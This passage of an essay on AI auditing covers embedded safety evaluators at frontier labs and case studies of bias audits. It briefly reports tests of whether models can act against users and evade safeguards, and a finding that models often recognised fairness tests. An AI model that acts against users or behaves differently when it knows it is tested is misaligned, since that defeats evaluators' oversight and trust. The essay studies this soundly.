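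Gyges goes further and suspects that the plan could be an attempt to avoid real oversight. That seems too strong, since Anthropic hasn't claimed that METR replaces a regulator and says embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". But a government might still decide that it doesn't need to send its own inspectors because a nonprofit is already there. A law could make that less likely. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, although the developers choose their own auditors.

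### Minimum conditions, and who meets them

On 18 September, shortly after the chief executives' pledges, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and Transluce signed it too, and they would gain from better terms. The letter sets five conditions:

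1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own them, have no other significant business with them and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak freely to the board. Redactions follow a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
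4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly meets all five conditions. OpenAI has a slightly wider range of evaluators, working with four organisations, while Anthropic works with METR and two others and is in early talks with several more. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to an employee's. No evaluator has much protection against losing access after an unwelcome report, and METR's admission about the OpenAI investigation shows why such protection is one of the conditions.

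The rule on redaction may be too loose to be effective. Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions would easily qualify as intellectual property, yet those redactions removed most of the best evidence. It would help to require companies to replace each important redaction with a summary, agreed with the evaluator, that discloses as much as the secret allows. METR's table already does some of this.

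The strongest complaints have been about access to people at OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. This could easily discourage the employees with the most to disclose from coming forward, especially after OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in a dispute over confidential information.

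OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme's work on assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Anthropic has also said that standards are missing, so this isn't just an excuse. But Altman's promise was about access, and OpenAI doesn't need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the November agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the promise.

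The evaluators mostly defend the agreements as a start. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. It had warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that without enough access, resources or influence, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

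That warning may apply to its own pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps so far that Apollo won't be able to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If so, Apollo can at least publish that it couldn't tell, and nobody could fairly advertise that result as a pass.

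## Whether audits find faults and get them fixed

An audit has failed if the auditors can't answer the question they set out to answer, which Apollo Research fears may happen with its pilot at OpenAI. Success is harder to define because people who call an audit effective can mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| An effective audit | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
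| finds real faults | Tests on systems with known faults, or a second audit that confirms the first; a count of faults missed as well as found |
| gets them repaired | The same measurement before and after, on the product people use, and a comparison with similar products that nobody audited |
| deters new ones | Fewer faults in systems whose makers expect an audit than in similar systems whose makers don't |
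| informs the public | Applicants, buyers or regulators who read the report and then judged the system more accurately |

Audits can find faults without achieving their wider purpose. New York's hiring law produced some audits with low impact ratios but did little to inform applicants, since only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit. The Gujarat experiment is unusual because it measured both the honesty of the audit reports and the pollution itself. Most evidence about AI audits covers only whether they find faults and, sometimes, whether the company then changed something.

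### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that audits get faults fixed comes from software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. In two standard sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well while failing on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of over 1,200 portraits of members of parliament. Across the three products, the highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

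This was an independent audit with black-box access. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 with the company names removed, then published them with the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
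|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the results, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days. It's tempting to read the gap between the top three rows and the bottom two as the effect of the audit. To estimate that effect properly, one would subtract the improvement that happened without an audit:

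$$\text{effect} = (\text{named}_{2017} - \text{named}_{2018}) - (\text{unnamed}_{2017} - \text{unnamed}_{2018})$$

For darker-skinned women, the average error of the three named companies fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 30.0% in 2017 to 7.5% in 2018. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in 2018, but nobody had tested them in 2017, so we don't know how much they changed. If they had also improved by 22.5 points, they would have started at about 49%, which is no better than guessing. An industry-wide trend is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

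But the named companies might have improved for reasons unrelated to the audit. In MIT News's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, IBM said that it had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model wasn't specifically a response to the paper. That work would have started in mid-2017, about half a year before IBM received the results. The comparison covers only five companies, so one such case matters a lot. The audit probably sped up the repairs, especially at Microsoft and Megvii, but we can't tell from the comparison by how much.

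The measured improvement also depends on who tests the software. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own recreation of the test, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

The repairs were also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White faces. IBM also built a more varied set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use.

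Gender Shades may have had its clearest effect on public debate. Campaigners, shareholders and members of Congress cited it when they challenged police use of facial recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. Those decisions came during mass protests against police racism, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

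### Language models as recruiters

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, usually by giving a model identical applications under different names. Auditors have to agree on what the fault is before anyone can fix it, but these studies often differ on that.

Early results looked bad for women and Black applicants. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) announced a study of three models that ranked résumés. According to HR Dive, the models preferred names associated with White people in 85% of cases and women's names in 11%.

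Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the answer depends on the model's age. They asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically White or typically Black name. Only pairs with different decisions affect the result. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got an interview, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named one did, and $n$ the total number of pairs, the gap is

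$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1\%$$

for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2023. That is larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies. But every model released since 2024 either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured men. The contrast between generations is less solid than the numbers suggest, because GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023.

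An audit's result also depends on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each applicant. The estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men than for women with the same work history, whichever type of recruiter the models were told to act as. Some of that gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones adjectives such as "empathetic". When the wording was the same for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

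These findings may be compatible, because a model could be more willing to interview a woman and still suggest a lower salary for her. Other findings are harder to reconcile. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *AI in hiring*, a VoxDev article in which An and colleagues summarise their own study, reports that leading models also favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

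The realism of the test may be part of the explanation. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12%, and according to Keita and colleagues they favoured Black and female candidates. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in tests without these details, no longer worked.

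At the other extreme, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. The study sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models and made 36 planned comparisons between groups. Without the correction, there would be an 84% chance that at least one comparison looked significant at the usual 5% level, even if there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent. The models did tend to prefer whichever candidate came first in a list, and this effect was about as large as any demographic difference measured.

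Models also identified the most obvious tests. Asked afterwards what a request was for, they described side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked the applicants equally in every such comparison. But they also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal ranks may reflect the identical applications rather than an effort to pass the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by varying the applicants' qualifications, the models rarely identified it as a test, and their rankings still showed no detectable racial difference.

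Even when people agree on the size of a gap between two groups' selection rates, it can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on how selective the employer is. If a model picks 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, which passes. If it picks 10% and 7%, the gap is still three percentage points, but the ratio is 0.70, which fails. A difference that looks trivial in a test with a high acceptance rate should therefore concern an employer that interviews only a small share of applicants.

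It's unclear whether any of these tests led to repairs. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the pattern they found comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers try to correct a model's behaviour. If so, developers may have overcorrected in response to years of published research on bias. Karvonen and Marks found a more precise repair, which is to neutralise the parts of a model's activations that represent race and gender. This usually cut the differences to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. But an employer that rents a model through an ordinary interface can't make that change.

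These studies also tested general-purpose models with instructions the researchers wrote. A vendor's product may use different instructions, remove names first or combine the model with other software. The tests are therefore a reason to audit the product, but they can't replace that audit.

### A health-care algorithm

Auditors who have a company's real records can sometimes find both a fault and its cause. The standard example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, Science, 2019).

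US hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The researchers had the scores and medical records of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the share of enrolled patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

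The algorithm's developers had trained it, without using race, to predict a patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were.

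An audit could easily have missed this, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups and so would have passed an accuracy test on the task its developers had set. The auditors had to question the task itself, and they needed medical records to do so. Querying the model or inspecting its weights wouldn't have been enough.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. The two teams then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the auditors had found the cause, because changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the bias. But the experiment used past data, so it doesn't show how many hospitals later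 used a corrected version, or whether more Black patients got help.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Legal settlements can require a company to repair a system and let an outsider check the results. In June 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case alleging that Meta's system discriminated in choosing who saw housing advertisements. According to *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), journalists' investigations had helped prompt such action. Meta agreed to stop using a tool for finding similar audiences in housing advertisements, and to build a system to make the people who saw an advertisement resemble the people eligible to see it.

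The department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the actual audience had to differ from the eligible one by no more than 10% in sex for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and by no more than 10% in estimated race or ethnicity for 81.0%. The consulting firm Guidehouse would verify the figures, and a court would oversee the agreement.

This is much closer to a financial audit than most AI audits are. It had a number to check, a deadline, and an authority that could act if Meta missed the target. The drawback is that a company will work towards whatever number the settlement contains. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the terms and tested the new system with real advertisements. It found that the system reduced the differences between groups but also raised the cost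 of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people.

The terms let Meta close a gap by showing an advertisement less to the favoured group, because they count how often Meta shows the advertisement, not how many different people see it. A verifier could therefore correctly report that Meta had met its target even if no additional Black user had seen an advertisement for a flat to rent. The independent researchers were useful because they could criticise the target, which wasn't the verifier's job.

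### What Twitter and Amsterdam found in their own systems

Internal audits are much harder to judge because companies rarely publish them. Twitter published one in 2021, after users noticed the previous year that its software for cropping pictures seemed to prefer White faces to Black ones. Twitter's own researchers tested the software with pairs of faces and reported the results in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). Compared with equal treatment, the software favoured White people by 4% and women by 8%.

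These differences were smaller than some of the users' examples had suggested, but the researchers also questioned whether an algorithm should choose the crop at all. Twitter had by then started showing most photographs uncropped on its phone apps. This went further than adjusting the model to remove the differences, because it returned the decision to the person posting the picture. Users deserve some of the credit, because they found and publicized the problem before the internal audit.

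Later in 2021, Twitter researchers and academic colleagues published *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár and colleagues), which used an experiment covering nearly two million accounts. Twitter had randomly kept some users on a chronological timeline, so the researchers could measure the ranking algorithm's effect. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left. The researchers couldn't explain why, and no particular fix followed. An outsider could hardly have run this experiment, because only Twitter could assign users to different timelines.

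Both studies came out while Twitter had a team devoted to the ethics of its algorithms. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed almost the whole team. A change of management can therefore quickly end even an honest and productive internal audit programme.

An audit can also stop a system before its full launch, as happened in Amsterdam. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or error. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed this difference in tests, and the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged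 Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

This audit worked by the standard of avoiding harm. The corrected model had looked acceptable on past data, which shows why a repaired model needs a second test in real use. But Amsterdam had no product to sell and had promised to be open about its algorithms. A company that had spent the same money on a product might have adjusted the model again or stopped testing it.

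### Which audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some audits had led to visible consequences, such as a fine, a redesign or the withdrawal of a system.

They judged that journalists' audits had the most impact and that campaign groups also did well, often by going to court. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to support for disabled people in Idaho. The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, so the audit it had commissioned deserves little of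 the credit.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's timing and the type of auditor matter less than its goal, its target and what happens after the measurement. Audits had more impact when auditors named a specific product, demanded a specific change and reached people who could force the company to act. Most academic papers stopped at measurement. Among those that audited a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias" in their abstracts but only 14% mentioned "accountability". *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) infers from these findings that an audit needs a stated problem and goal as well as a method.

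The advice is sensible, but the ranking of auditors is less reliable. The researchers compared journalism from two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, with whole programmes of academic conferences, and famous examples will look more effective than a broad sample. Their academic search also left out general science journals, so it missed the health-care study in Science. A newspaper investigation can produce a hearing within weeks, while an academic method may take years to influence anyone.

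Published audits of every kind are a selected sample. Journalists often start from a tip and have little reason to publish a story about an algorithm that works. Companies have the opposite incentive, as with the New York employers who paid for audits and didn't post them. Counting published audits therefore overstates how common faults are if most come from journalists, and understates it if most come from vendors. Correcting for this requires knowing how many audits went unpublished. Internal audits that quietly led to a repair are also missing from the count, so internal auditing may be more effective than it looks.

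### Is a weak audit worse than none?

According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, an inadequate audit can do harm by giving false assurance or excusing a fault it should have exposed. For example, the Federal Trade Commission required Google to undergo privacy assessments under a settlement. One assessment suggested that Google was complying perfectly in a period when courts ruled against it in several cases, including some that suggested it had broken wiretapping laws.

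In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit, which the German Marshall Fund also uses as an example of audit-washing. It fits less well, because the audit told the public about real faults. The auditors' final report, in 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook said it wouldn't make every change the auditors wanted, and nothing obliged it to. But if we called every audit that didn't lead to fixes audit-washing, we would be blaming honest auditors for their clients' choices.

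People who defend weak audits reply that standards improve only with practice. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, judges that New York's law "resoundingly failed" to make hiring fairer, but credits it with creating a standard test. Auditors also told her that some companies had adopted wider safeguards because of the law. One interviewee compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the better ones. That interviewee sold services to companies preparing for audits, and would gain from more such laws.

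The disagreement is about whether a weak audit adds to other checks or replaces them. In a made-up example, 20 out of 100 hiring tools are faulty, employers' own checks would catch half of the faulty tools, and a weak audit would catch 30% of them. Without the audit, 10 faulty tools remain in use. If employers keep checking and the two checks are independent, the audit reduces this to 7. If employers see the certificate and stop checking, 14 remain, which is worse than having no audit.

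There's little direct evidence about which of these is more common. In New York, few people could find an audit, so the audits probably didn't reassure many people. A certificate on a vendor's sales page is more dangerous, because buyers will see it and may not read further. A law that accepts a weak audit as a defence against discrimination claims is also more dangerous. A weak audit is therefore usually better than none if the auditor states plainly in the report what they didn't check, and if regulators and courts can still ignore a pass. In the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act, auditors must at least explain where they reached no conclusion.

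### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have randomly assigned AI companies or products to be audited and then measured whether the audited ones improved more. The randomised experiment at Twitter measured the effects of an algorithm, not of an audit. Gender Shades comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it lacks a first measurement for the companies it didn't name. Evidence about deterrence is weaker still, because auditors can't count the faults that developers avoided.

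A trial would be possible for hiring tools. Researchers could measure the faults in a large group of tools, send the results to a random half of the vendors, and measure all the tools again six months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tools needed in each half is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{\delta^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average share of tools repaired across the two halves and $\delta$ is the difference between them. If 20% of vendors would repair their tools anyway and 40% would do so after an audit, $\bar{p}$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.2, which gives 84 faulty tools in each half. The ethical difficulty is that researchers would know about faults in the second half and keep quiet while applicants lost jobs. They could shorten the delay, or send everyone the results and randomise only whether they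 publish them, which would test the effect of publicity instead.

Safety audits of the most advanced models, however, would be hard to test in a trial. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and even if all of them took part, the trial could detect only a very large effect.
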